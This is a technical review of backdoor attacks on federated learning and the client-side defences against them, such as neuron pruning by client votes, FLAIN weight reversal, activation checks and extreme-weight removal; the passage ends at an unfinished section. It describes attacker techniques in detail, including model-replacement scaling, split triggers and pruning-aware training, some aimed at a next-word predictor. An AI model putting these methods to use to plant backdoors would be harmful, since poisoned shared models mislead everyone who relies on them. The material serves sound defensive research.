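# Client-side backdoor detection and defence in federated learning without sharing client data

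## How backdoors enter federated learning and what a client can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays spread over many devices or institutions, called clients. Clients may be phones that use their owners' typing to improve a keyboard's next-word suggestions, or hospitals that want a common diagnostic model but cannot pool their patients' records. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method's name and basic algorithm. A client's training examples never leave its device. This protects privacy, but it also means nobody else observes the client's training. An attacker who controls a client can therefore teach the shared model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen.

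Most defences run on the server that combines the clients' model updates. A smaller group uses the clients themselves, because they have real data to test the model on, which the server lacks. How much clients can help depends on how a backdoor gets in and what an honest client can notice.

### One round of training

The models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons, connected by numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Federated learning trains a model in rounds. In each round, a central server picks some clients, usually at random, and sends them the current shared model, called the global model. Each client trains it further on its own data, typically for a few passes, to produce a local model. The client then returns its update, which is the difference between its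 local model and the global model it received. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the global model, which it uses to start the next round.

Write G_t for the weights of the global model in round t, L_i for the local model of client i, and m for the number of clients in the round. Federated averaging is then

$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i - G_t\right)$$

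Averaging weights works only because all clients start from the same model. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks, the averaged network performed better than either original if both had started from the same weights, but performed badly if they had started from different random weights.

The original algorithm weighted each client by the number of its training examples. Work on attacks mostly gives every client the same weight, as in the formula above. The reason, which Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give in *BackFed*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, is that a malicious client could otherwise claim an enormous dataset and gain influence that way. Many versions also multiply the average by a global learning rate, which sets how far the model moves in one round. (The formula in *BackFed* has a minus sign in front of the average, and so has the one in Molina-Coronado's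 *Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024). Both define the update as local model minus global model, so the sign has to be plus; a minus would push the model away from what the clients had learned.)

### What the attacker trains

A malicious client wants two things of the model at once: ordinary behaviour on ordinary inputs, and a label of the attacker's choosing, the target label, on any input that carries a certain pattern or feature, the trigger. Molina-Coronado writes the training objective as a sum of two averages:

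$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\frac{1}{|D^p|}\sum_{(x^p,t)\in D^p}\ell\big(f_\theta(x^p),t\big)$$

Here θ denotes the model's weights, f_θ(x) its prediction on input x, and ℓ the loss on a single example. D is the client's clean data with its true labels y. D^p is a poisoned copy of some of that data, in which the attacker has added the trigger to each input and replaced the label with the target t. The second average teaches the model the backdoor, and the first keeps the backdoor hidden by preserving performance on clean data, since a model trained only on poisoned examples would get noticeably worse at its ordinary task.

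In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) describe an attacker who controls a compromised client's data, its training procedure and the weights it sends, and can change all three from round to round. The attacker does not control the server's averaging or the other clients' training. An attacker who knows the defence can also add a term to the training objective that penalises whatever the defence looks for, such as an unusual distance from the global model. A single parameter sets the balance between learning the backdoor and avoiding detection. Attackers who train with the defence in mind are called adaptive, and tests that leave them out are weak evidence that a defence works.

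Two numbers measure how well an attack has worked. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly, which the attacker wants to leave unchanged. The attack success rate, called backdoor accuracy in several older papers, is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review with new experiments, counts only inputs whose true label is not the target, because inputs that really belong to the target class would otherwise count as successes. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried a weak attack with "bird" as the target label, it failed completely, but they still measured a backdoor accuracy of 10% because one image in ten really was a bird.

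Researchers can compute the attack success rate because they planted the backdoor themselves, but Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) point out in *BaFFLe* that a defender in the field cannot, because only the attacker knows which inputs trigger the backdoor. A client-side method therefore has to rely on a side effect of the backdoor or guess the trigger.

How visible the side effects are depends partly on the trigger. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) covers three kinds, including pixel triggers and label swaps. A pixel trigger is a fixed pattern, such as a red rectangle, that the attacker adds to an image. Honest clients are unlikely to have it in their data. In a label swap, the attacker relabels all examples of one class as another, so the class itself acts as the trigger. This should be comparatively easy to catch, because any honest client with examples of that class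 can see the model misclassify them.

A semantic trigger is a feature of the scene, so the attacker does not need to alter the image when the model is in use. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained an image classifier to label cars with racing stripes as birds, and a next-word predictor to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) used an image-editing model to add realistic black sunglasses to people in photographs. Honest clients may well have a few pictures with such a feature, although in the 2018 experiments only the attacker did. When honest clients' data contain something similar, the attack still succeeds, but the global model loses the backdoor faster.

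An attacker with several clients can also split a pixel trigger into pieces and have each client train on one. Lian and colleagues showed in 875 training runs that the advantage researchers had long seen in this distributed attack, compared with an attack by one client with the whole trigger, comes mainly from having more attackers. They also found that in models trained on pieces, the most effective single piece achieved a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate, against 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. This second finding is arguably more important for anyone who searches a model for triggers, because the search may turn up several partly working triggers when the attacker designed only one.

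### How one client moves the average

Suppose ten clients take part in a round, nine of them honest, and the backdoor requires the global model to move by 1 in a direction where the honest updates contribute nothing. The malicious client trains its backdoor and submits an update of size 1 in that direction. The server averages the ten updates, so the global model moves by only 0.1. If the client multiplies its update by ten before sending it, the global model moves by 1, and the backdoor is fully implanted in a single round.

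In general, if X is the model the attacker would like everyone to have, the malicious client submits G_t + m(X − G_t) as its local model. Put into the averaging formula, this gives

$$G_{t+1} = X + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{honest } i}\left(L_i - G_t\right)$$

The new global model is the attacker's model plus whatever remains of the honest updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues called this attack "model replacement". It depends on the honest updates roughly cancelling out, which tends to happen late in training, when the model has nearly settled. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found that the honest updates did not cancel out in their experiments, and used a scaling factor between 1 and the number of clients.

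In the 2018 tests, one malicious client out of 100, selected in a single round, immediately raised an image classifier's backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without affecting its main-task accuracy. In repeated attacks, an attacker who controlled 1% of the clients and used scaling did as well as one who controlled 20% and only poisoned the training data.

However, scaling makes the malicious update far longer than the others, and a server that can see individual updates can cap their length. The attacker may respond by scaling only up to the cap, dividing the work among several clients, or poisoning over many rounds without scaling. In the example with ten clients, suppose the malicious client takes part in every round, aims at the same model X each time and never scales. The remaining distance to X then shrinks by a tenth per round, so after ten rounds the model has covered about 65% of the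 way, provided that honest training does not undo the change. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic than such repeated poisoning. Dao and colleagues also use repeated attacks as their main test, with 10% of clients malicious and any of them eligible for selection in each of 300 rounds. Because a single scaled update is the most conspicuous attack available, a defence's results against it may not carry over to repeated poisoning.

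### Why honest updates look unusual too

To guard against malicious clients, a server can compare client updates and set aside the ones that differ from the rest. This is reasonable when all clients draw their data at random from the same pool, but real clients' data are non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), which means that the distributions differ from client to client. *Federated Learning in Edge Computing* (Alhawas and Rassam, 2026) gives the example of hospitals whose patients differ in demographics and medical conditions.

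Some experimenters imitate this by giving each client one over-represented main label, or by restricting each client to one or two classes. Many draw the class shares from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controls how uneven the split is. In an extreme case, one client holds only pictures of ships and another only pictures of deer. Each client's update pushes the model towards its own class at the expense of the other, even though both clients are honest. A malicious client that trains mostly on ordinary data, with a few poisoned examples mixed in, may well look more typical than either.

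Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured how inaccurate honest clients' models can be. They continued training an image classifier that had already reached 91% accuracy. Over 100 rounds, 28 of the 100 participants submitted at least one local model with 10% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes. A server that rejected every inaccurate model would have discarded many models from honest clients.

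*BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for federated learning without a central server, found that non-IID data still hurt some defences far more than others, and most of all those that rely on honest updates being similar. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the nearest comparably effective earlier defence wrongly flagged 31 to 32% of honest clients under non-IID conditions. Its own method, which also runs on the server, brought false alarms below 10% and kept the attack success rate below 2.1%. Non-IID data therefore weaken outlier tests without making them useless, and a client-side defence has to compete with server-side methods that are still improving.

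Diversity in the clients' data also helps them detect backdoors. Andreina and colleagues argue that an attacker can tune a backdoor to leave no trace on the data it has, but cannot easily do so for data it has never seen, and the honest clients together hold a great deal of such data. However, a client that has only images of ships cannot reliably judge a model trained on images of deer, and may mistake an honest change for an attack.

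### Who sees what

As *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) assumes, the server can usually observe the local updates and some technical information about the exchange, but it has no raw client data and no trusted test set of its own. If the system uses secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates, the server cannot inspect individual updates either.

Unlike the server, a client has real data, but it normally sees no other client's model. It knows its own local model and receives the global model whenever the server selects it, so it can store earlier global models and compare them with the current one. It may suspect that the global model has a backdoor without being able to tell who put it there. Rieger and colleagues instead send every local model of the round to other clients for testing. They keep the models inside a protected area of the processor, because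 a model can reveal information about its training data. Malicious clients receive the same global models and also know the trigger, so they can check after each round how well the attack is working.

Client-side defences are often described as working "without access to raw data". This means that the party making the decision, usually the server, has no raw data, although most of these methods still depend on the clients' raw data. Each client computes on its own data and sends out only a summary, a verdict or a changed update. Wu and colleagues, for example, have each client run its own images through the global model and record each neuron's average activation, the value that the neuron puts out. The client keeps these averages on the device and sends only a ranking of the neurons, or a string of zeros and ones that marks which neurons it would keep. Wu and colleagues preferred this to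 sending the averages because they thought exact values might reveal something about the data and would be easier for a malicious client to manipulate. A ranking still reveals some information, though less than the averages would.

The term "client-side" also varies in scope. Dao and colleagues apply it to defences that change local training or add noise to the updates. One of their examples is *FL-WBC* (2021), in which clients counter an attack that has already polluted the global model. More broadly, the term covers any defence in which clients' devices do part of the work, even if the server makes the final decision. This wider sense includes voting schemes such as *BaFFLe* and the rankings of Wu and colleagues.

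### The honest majority

Nearly every method that combines reports from several clients assumes that most of them are honest, meaning that they follow the protocol. Rieger and colleagues require that fewer than half of the clients be malicious, both overall and in each round, and Andreina and colleagues require the same in each round. Server-side methods such as *FedSurrogate* also need an honest majority. Voting depends on this assumption because malicious clients can vote as they please. Even with an honest majority, if 49% of the voters are malicious and accept every poisoned model, one mistaken honest vote can be enough to let such a model through.

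An honest majority among all clients does not guarantee one in every round, either. If 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random, at least five of those drawn will be malicious in about 36% of rounds. With 10 malicious clients in 100, this happens about once in 1,500 rounds. A client that repairs only its own copy of the model, as Molina-Coronado proposes, is less exposed to this because it doesn't rely on a vote that other clients could corrupt.

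Honest clients can still hold poisoned data. *ProtegoFed* (2026) deals with a setting where all clients follow the protocol, but some of their training examples have been poisoned without their knowledge. If the poison is widespread, an honest majority does not protect the model, and a client that tests the model on its own data would be using poisoned examples.

The main client-side methods differ in what the client examines and in what it gives away:

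| Method | What the client reads | What leaves the device | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron pruning (Wu and colleagues) | Average activation of each neuron on its own data | A ranking of neurons, or a string of zeros and ones | Removes |
| Adjusting extreme weights (Wu and colleagues) | The global model's weights | Nothing about the data | Removes |
| Per-class error check (Andreina and colleagues) | Errors of the new and earlier global models on its own data | A vote on the new global model | Detects |
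| Hidden-layer comparison (Rieger and colleagues) | Outputs of each layer of other clients' models on its own data | A vote on each local model | Detects |
| Trigger search and patching (Molina-Coronado) | The global model's response to candidate triggers on its own data | No triggers; only the ordinary updates | Removes |
| Changed local training (*FL-WBC*) | Its own data and the global model, during training | A changed update | Prevents it from persisting |

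## Finding backdoor neurons from how client data activates them

Neural networks usually have more neurons than their task needs, and a backdoor can make use of the spare ones. An early study of traffic-sign recognition found that triggered images activate certain neurons that stay dormant on ordinary images. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, found the same pattern in networks for face and speech recognition, and built a defence on it. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can run clean data through the model, note which neurons hardly respond, and remove them. In federated learning the clients hold the data, so they have to measure the activations.

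### Pruning dormant neurons

Liu and colleagues considered a customer who has paid someone else to train a network and wants to remove any backdoor before using it. The customer runs a clean validation set through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image, and each filter produces a channel, a map of where a certain feature occurs. Work on pruning treats each channel as one neuron. The customer then prunes (removes) the neurons one by one, starting with the lowest average activation, and stops when accuracy on the validation set falls below a chosen limit.

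Pruning has roughly three phases. It first removes neurons that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changes nothing. It then removes neurons that only the trigger activates, and the attack success rate falls sharply while accuracy holds steady. Finally, it removes neurons that ordinary inputs need, accuracy drops, and the customer stops. In the three networks that Liu and colleagues tested, the attack success rate fell sharply only after pruning had removed 68 to 82% of the layer's neurons. The customer cannot see this fall without triggered inputs, and so has to prune as far as accuracy allows.

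When pruning was allowed to reduce accuracy by about 4%, it cut the success rate of a face-recognition backdoor triggered by sunglasses from 99% to 0%. The rate fell from 77% to 13% for a spoken-digit backdoor triggered by a noise pattern, and from 98% to 35% for a traffic-sign backdoor triggered by a sticky note. The traffic-sign attack is harder to stop because any wrong label counts as a success.

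Liu and colleagues also briefly retrained (fine-tuned) the pruned networks on clean data. Combining pruning and fine-tuning cut the speech attack's success rate to 2%, while fine-tuning alone left it at 44%. Fine-tuning on clean data adjusts only the weights of neurons that the data activates, so dormant neurons keep the weights the attacker gave them.

### How clients vote on what to prune

This procedure needs one party that has both the model and a representative clean dataset. A federated server has no such dataset, and no single client's data represents all clients' data. In 2020, Wu and colleagues therefore divided the measuring among the clients, and in 2022 they revised the method in *Toward Cleansing Backdoored Neural Networks in Federated Learning*.

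After training has ended, the server sends the global model to all clients. Each client runs its own training images through the model and looks at the last convolutional layer, which has C channels of H by W values each. For every image it adds up the values in a channel, and then it averages these sums over its images:

$$a_{i,c}=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{w=1}^{W} z_{c,h,w}(x_{i,j})$$

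Here a_{i,c} is the average activation of channel c on client i's data, n_i is the number of that client's images, x_{i,j} is its j-th image, and z_{c,h,w} is the value of channel c at position (h, w).

In the ranking vote, each client sorts the channels by average activation and sends their places in the order, from 1 to C. The server averages the places that the N clients have given to each channel:

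$$R_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_{i,c}$$

Place 1 stands here for the most dormant channel, so the server prunes in order of increasing R_c. (The two versions of the method number the places in opposite directions, which makes no difference as long as the server starts at the dormant end.)

Suppose the layer has 50 neurons and five clients vote, one of them malicious. The four honest clients submit the same order, with the backdoor neuron in place 1. The malicious client copies their order but moves the backdoor neuron to place 50. Its average place becomes (4 × 1 + 50)/5 = 10.8, which puts it about tenth in the pruning order. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the server typically pruned between 30 and 40 of the 50 neurons, so it would still prune the backdoor neuron. Even with two malicious clients in five, the average would be only 20.6.

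A malicious client can more easily save a backdoor neuron that is near the pruning cut-off. If the honest clients rank the neuron 30th and the malicious client again ranks it 50th, its average rank is 34. Four more neurons now rank ahead of it, so a server that prunes 32 neurons removes three of those four and leaves the backdoor neuron in place.

Wu and colleagues designed their second scheme, the majority vote, to reduce this kind of influence. The server announces a pruning rate, and each client returns a mask with a 0 for every neuron that it would prune and a 1 for every neuron that it would keep. The server adds up the masks and prunes the neurons with the fewest keep votes first. In the example, a pruning rate of 64% means that each client marks 32 of the 50 neurons for removal. Whether the honest clients had the backdoor neuron in place 1 or place 30, it gets one keep vote out of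 five, and the server prunes it. A malicious client can no longer express a stronger preference than anybody else. (The formula for the masks in the 2022 version sets the share of ones equal to the pruning rate. That is right only if 1 means "prune"; with 1 for "keep", the share of ones is one minus the pruning rate.)

Wu and colleagues also argue that a false ranking does more damage in a larger layer. A neuron does move more places in a larger layer, but its relative position hardly changes more. With 500 neurons and the same five clients, the malicious vote would move the backdoor neuron from first to about hundredth, which is still a fifth of the way down the list.

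The example assumes that the honest clients agree, but with non-IID data they often will not. In most of the experiments of Wu and colleagues, each of ten clients held only three of the ten classes, so on average three clients held any given class. A neuron that responds mainly to the digit 7 would look dormant to the other seven clients, who would vote to remove it along with the backdoor. Real neurons are rarely so specialised, but the tendency is the same, so low activation across most clients can indicate a rare class as well as a backdoor. The malicious vote also decides the outcome when the honest votes split evenly.

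The server therefore uses the vote only to decide the order of pruning. It prunes neurons in that order, checks accuracy on a small validation set as it goes, and stops when removing the next neuron lowers accuracy by more than one percentage point. If it has no validation set, it sends the order to the clients, who report the accuracy they measure at different pruning rates. This takes an extra round of communication and gives malicious clients a second chance to lie. The majority vote may also need more rounds because nobody knows the best pruning rate in advance, although Wu and colleagues found that rates between 30% and 70% worked well.

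### Results of pruning alone

The most detailed test used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and a small network with 50 channels in its last convolutional layer. The attacker added a pattern of a few pixels to images of one digit so that the model would classify them as another. Wu and colleagues tried all 18 pairs of original and target digits that included a 9. Before pruning, every backdoor worked at least 99.6% of the time.

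Pruning brought the attack success rate below 10% in 5 of the 18 cases with rankings and in 7 with masks. In all the other cases, the rate stayed above 97%. The table also includes results for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For CIFAR-10, four attackers each trained on a piece of the trigger.

| Test | Label pairs | Average attack success, before and after | Pairs below 10% | Average main-task accuracy, before and after |
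|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ranking vote | 18 | 99.9% → 72.4% | 5 | 98.4% → 95.8% |
| MNIST, majority vote | 18 | 99.9% → 61.3% | 7 | 98.4% → 95.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9 | 99.7% → 23.6% | 6 | 88.1% → 82.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 87.6% → 46.6% | 2 | 72.4% → 71.9% |

The advantage of masks over rankings on MNIST comes from two label pairs. When the attacker wanted 1s classified as 9s, both votes led the server to prune 38 channels, but the attack success rate was 99.9% after the ranking vote and 0.3% after the majority vote, so the two lists evidently differed in at least one channel that mattered. When the attacker wanted 9s classified as 4s, the ranking vote ended after 34 channels with the backdoor fully working, and the majority vote ended after 35 with the backdoor almost gone. Because the result can depend on one or two channels near the cut-off, 7 successes for masks against 5 for rankings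 is weak evidence that masks are better in general.

The stopping rule also does not limit the total loss of accuracy. Each step can lower accuracy by less than one point, but the losses add up, and on Fashion-MNIST they came to more than five points. In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, Fang and Chen (2023) found that this method, with its added step of removing extreme weights, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.7% to 63.3% when there was no attack. They also found that backdoors survived because pruning could not identify the right parameters.

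Wu and colleagues conclude that the effect of pruning depends on which labels the attacker chooses, but their results suggest that other factors matter too. Pruning defeated the backdoor from 9 to 1 in the test with 18 pairs. In a separate test of the same pair with triggers of one, three, five, seven and nine pixels, it defeated only the nine-pixel trigger, and the other four backdoors still worked at least 96.9% of the time. The server pruned at least 37 channels in the first test and between 22 and 34 in the second. Stopping earlier may explain some of the surviving backdoors, but it cannot explain all of them, because pruning only 30 channels was enough to defeat the nine-pixel trigger.

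### Neurons that serve both tasks

Some of the neurons that support the backdoor also help the model classify ordinary images. When the attacker on MNIST wanted the model to classify 9s as 2s, pruning lowered the attack success rate before it lowered main-task accuracy, so the server could remove the backdoor. When the target was 0, accuracy fell first, and the server had to stop pruning while the backdoor was still intact.

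This overlap arose in Wu and colleagues' tests without any special effort by the attacker, but Liu and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can produce it deliberately. Their "pruning-aware" attacker trains a clean network, prunes its dormant neurons, and trains the backdoor into the neurons that remain. If these have too little capacity for both the main task and the backdoor, the attacker puts back one neuron at a time until they have enough. The attacker then restores all the pruned neurons, with their biases (constants added to a neuron's weighted inputs) lowered so that they stay dormant. A defender who prunes the least active neurons would remove only these restored neurons.

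Against this attack on the face recogniser, pruning did not stop the backdoor until accuracy on clean images had fallen below 23%. For speech, pruning enough to lower the attack success rate to 13% reduced accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack. Fine-tuning on clean data did help against this attack, because the backdoor neurons were also active on clean inputs and so changed during training. Fine-tuning is less dependable in federated learning, because malicious clients take part in it and can restore the backdoor.

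Wu and colleagues think a pruning-aware attack is nearly impossible in federated learning, because the attacker would need the final mask, which all the clients create together. They also tested such an attack, along with false rankings, against their complete defence with 10% of clients malicious, and found almost no effect. But an attacker may not need the exact mask. A malicious client receives the global model, so it can measure activations on its own data and estimate which neurons the others will call dormant. The estimate will be rough if its data differ from theirs, and averaging with honest updates may partly undo its changes to the model. A determined attacker with several clients might well overcome these practical obstacles.

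The vote also becomes less effective as the number of attackers grows. When Wu and colleagues made more of the ten clients malicious, pruning alone no longer identified the backdoor neurons, because the attackers' rankings moved those neurons out of the range that the server prunes.

But malicious votes are not the main problem, because pruning by clean activation is unreliable even when the defender holds all the data. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, explain why by reference to the quantity that a defender would ideally measure, the trigger-activated change of a neuron:

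$$\mathrm{TAC}_k=\mathbb{E}_x\big[f_k(x+\delta)-f_k(x)\big]$$

Here f_k(x) is the activation of neuron k on a clean input x, δ is the trigger, and the average runs over clean inputs. A large value means the trigger strongly activates the neuron. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure only the second term. A neuron with low clean activation may respond to the trigger or to nothing, and one with high clean activation may respond even more strongly to the trigger.

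Iwahana and colleagues tested fine-pruning against six attacks outside federated learning, giving the defender 5% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, five of the six attacks succeeded at most 14% of the time after fine-pruning. BadNets, the simple patch attack on which researchers had first observed dormant backdoor neurons, still succeeded 100% of the time. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, the average attack success rate after fine-pruning was 65%, again with BadNets at 100%. *Fine-Pruning*'s good results of 2018 therefore do not carry over to newer tests, even for the kind of trigger that inspired the method. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports that pruning the least active neurons also fails against attacks that leave all training labels correct in networks whose neurons communicate by pulses, because the model learns the trigger in neurons that clean inputs already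 use.

Iwahana and colleagues estimate the missing quantity from clean data. For each class, they calculate the smallest shift in the last hidden layer's outputs that would make the model assign every clean example to that class. The shift is unusually small for a backdoor's target class, because the attacker has already trained the model to switch to that class easily. They then fine-tune the model to give the correct labels even when that shift is added to its hidden-layer outputs. Average attack success fell to 2.4% on both datasets.

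A client has everything this calculation requires, but non-IID data would probably make the result misleading. If a client has only pictures of ships, the model needs no shift to classify them all as ships, so "ship" would look like the attacker's target. Several clients would have to pool their measurements somehow, as they do in the ranking vote, for the method to be much use in federated learning.

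### Reversing what training taught the dormant inputs

When a neuron serves both tasks, pruning it removes the useful part together with the harmful part. Ding, Yang and Huang (2025), in *FLAIN*, a method first released in 2024, move the intervention to a later point in the network and change weights instead of deleting them. They work on the first fully connected layer after the convolutional layers, in which every neuron receives all of the previous layer's outputs. The layer's output is

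$$h=b+\sum_i x_i\,w_i$$

where x_i is the i-th neuron input, w_i is the vector of weights that carries this input to the neurons of the layer, and b is a constant vector. An input that is close to zero on clean data contributes almost nothing to h, whatever its weights are. A trigger that makes the same input large can use those weights to push the prediction towards the target label.

FLAIN runs once, after training has ended:

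1. The server has saved the layer's initial weights from before the first round. It subtracts them from the final weights to get the change Δw_i that the whole of training made to each weight vector. (The paper calls this the "weight update", but it covers all rounds and all clients, unlike a single client's update.)
2. It runs a clean auxiliary dataset through the model, and records the average of every neuron input and the model's accuracy.
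3. It sets a threshold λ slightly above the lowest of these averages. For every input whose average is at or below λ, it reverses the change, so that the weights become w_i⁰ − Δw_i instead of w_i⁰ + Δw_i, where w_i⁰ denotes the initial weights.
4. It measures accuracy again. If the loss is smaller than a tolerance ρ, it raises λ by a small step and repeats the reversal with the larger set of inputs.
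5. Once the loss reaches ρ, it rescales the layer's weights to their original overall size and returns the model.

Ding and colleagues used steps of 0.0001 for λ and a tolerance of at most 3.5 percentage points. Their algorithm, as written, returns the first model that exceeds the tolerance, but a cautious defender could easily keep the previous one.

A small example shows why reversing can work better than pruning. Suppose training raised one of the weights from 0.02 to 0.50, and this weight leads to a neuron that favours the attacker's label. Reversal subtracts the change of 0.48 from the starting value, giving 0.02 − 0.48 = −0.46. If the trigger raises the input to 3, the input originally adds 1.5 to that neuron. It adds nothing after pruning and subtracts 1.38 after reversal, so the trigger now counts against the attacker's label. On clean data, where the input averages 0.01, reversal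 changes the sum by only about 0.01. However, reversal does more harm than pruning on an unusual clean image that activates the input strongly.

Ding and colleagues tested FLAIN with ten clients, four of them malicious, using three label pairs on each of four datasets. They compared it with several server-side defences and with plain pruning of the same layer. Plain pruning already brought the attack success rate to 3% or less on MNIST and on EMNIST, which adds handwritten letters, leaving little to improve. The difference was large on CIFAR-10. With evenly distributed data and the full trigger at every malicious client, plain pruning left attack success rates of 84%, 15% and 65% for the three label pairs, while FLAIN left 0.3% or less. Main-task accuracy fell by 0.5 to 2.6 points.

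With non-IID data and a trigger split among the malicious clients, plain pruning left the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 between 79% and 92%, compared with just under 2% for FLAIN. The loss of accuracy was larger here, up to 4.8 points. Plain pruning in these tests used clean, balanced data and no votes that a malicious client could have falsified, so its failures on CIFAR-10 support the view that low activation alone is a poor guide to which weights to remove, and that how the defender treats low-activation weights matters a good deal.

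In a further test with 20 clients, FLAIN kept the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 near zero as the share of malicious clients rose from 10% to 50%, as one would expect of a method that takes no reports from clients. It did slightly worse when the attackers poisoned less of their data. With 20% of it poisoned, the attack succeeded 3.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 and accuracy fell from 82.1% to 77.1%. With 60% poisoned, the attack succeeded 1.0% of the time and accuracy fell by less than one point. The attacks used a pixel trigger, in centralised and distributed versions. Neither attacker adapted its training to FLAIN, and one who routed the backdoor through inputs that are active on clean data, as in the pruning-aware attack, would leave FLAIN little to reverse.

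As published, FLAIN runs on the server, which must hold the auxiliary dataset. This dataset had 60 clean images per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 per class for the other three datasets. In additional tests, 20 images per class were enough on every dataset, and more made little difference. A server in a hospital network or a keyboard app may not have even this modest amount of data. Ding and colleagues leave a version that needs no auxiliary data to future work.

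FLAIN needs little computation, and the only thing a client lacks is the initial weights of one layer, which the server could send. The difficulty is again class imbalance. If a client has no images of deer, the neuron inputs that respond to deer will be close to zero on its data, and FLAIN will change the weights behind them so that they count against the correct answer. The client's accuracy test also contains no deer, so it would not detect the damage and stop the process. A client with examples of every class could probably repair its own copy of the model. The others would first need to combine their averages, for instance by sending the server rankings of the neuron inputs, and would need to report accuracy back as in the scheme of Wu and colleagues. The published tests do not cover this federated version.

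### Checking activations when the model is in use

A defender can also leave the model unchanged and watch the dormant neurons while the model makes predictions. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Homomorphically Encrypted Federated Learning* (Mastour, Haidar and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to systems in which clients encrypt their updates and the server adds them up without decrypting them. The server cannot compare the encrypted updates, so the defence monitors only the finished global model.

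The defender uses a small clean dataset to identify neurons with low activation and measure how active they normally are. It uses these measurements to set a separate threshold for each class. When the model later classifies an input, the defender rejects the prediction if the activity of these neurons exceeds the threshold for the predicted class.

Suppose that on clean images of a 7, a dormant neuron has an average activation of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A threshold three standard deviations above the average would be 0.25. If the model labels a new image as a 7 and the neuron's activation is 2, something other than an ordinary 7 has probably produced the label. Separate thresholds for each class make sense because a neuron that is silent for one class may be mildly active for another, so a single threshold would be too strict for some classes or too loose for others.

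Mastour and colleagues report that the method detected 100% of poisoned images in a model with 90% main-task accuracy, on which the attack otherwise succeeded 99% of the time. The method adds no work during training, and they describe it as robust to non-IID data because it does not compare clients. However, a threshold of zero would also catch every poisoned image, so the method's practical value depends equally on how many ordinary inputs it rejects.

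The backdoor stays in the model, so everyone who uses it has to run the check. But a mistake means one rejected prediction instead of a permanent loss of accuracy, and a bad threshold is easy to correct. The clean dataset can be small, but it needs examples of every class for which the defender wants a threshold. The attacker's target class is the most important one to include, but the defender doesn't know which class that is.

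A client that runs the model on its own device could set thresholds from its own data for the classes it holds, without trusting other clients' votes. It would have no baseline for the remaining classes. If some of its examples contained the trigger, they would raise the baseline and make the check more lenient. Like pruning, the check can only detect a trigger that works through dormant neurons. It would have much more difficulty with the label pairs on which pruning failed in the MNIST tests, where backdoor and ordinary digits relied on the same neurons.

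## Finding and removing extreme weights

Pruning fails when the backdoor and ordinary predictions rely on the same neurons. Wu and colleagues therefore added a step that keeps the neurons and removes only their unusually large weights. A backdoor has to outweigh all the evidence for the correct label, and they argue that a few neurons can do this only with extreme values.

### Why a backdoor may need extreme values

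Suppose a model has to choose between an image's correct label and the attacker's target label. The output layer computes a score for each label. Leaving biases aside, the target's score minus the correct label's score is a single sum:

$$s=\sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here x_i is the i-th neuron input, and w_i is its weight in the target label's score minus its weight in the correct label's score. The target label scores higher than the correct label when s is above zero.

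Suppose that n neurons support the correct label and that each lowers s by a typical amount c. When the trigger is present, k other neurons support the target label, and each raises s by w times x. The attack succeeds only if

$$k\,w\,x>n\,c,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad w\,x>\frac{n}{k}\,c$$

If 30 neurons support the correct label and five support the target, the attack succeeds only if those five contribute, on average, more than six times as much as an ordinary neuron. This requires large inputs, large weights or both. If k neurons support the target and n neurons each contribute c to the correct label, a defender who keeps all inputs below X and all weights below W blocks the attack whenever kWX is smaller than nc.

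This argument assumes that more neurons support the correct label than the target label. If k is as large as n, the attacker can succeed with ordinary weights. Wu and colleagues say they observed this majority but do not report how many neurons support each label. The argument also assumes that the neurons for the correct label stay active when the trigger is present, although a trigger might cover the features they respond to.

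The argument has another gap, because the sum describes the output layer, while Wu and colleagues remove weights from the last convolutional layer. Their MNIST network has two fully connected layers after that one. Large weights there could amplify a modest signal, and the method does not examine them. The argument gives a good reason to look for extreme weights, but it doesn't prove that every backdoor has them.

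### Limiting inputs and weights

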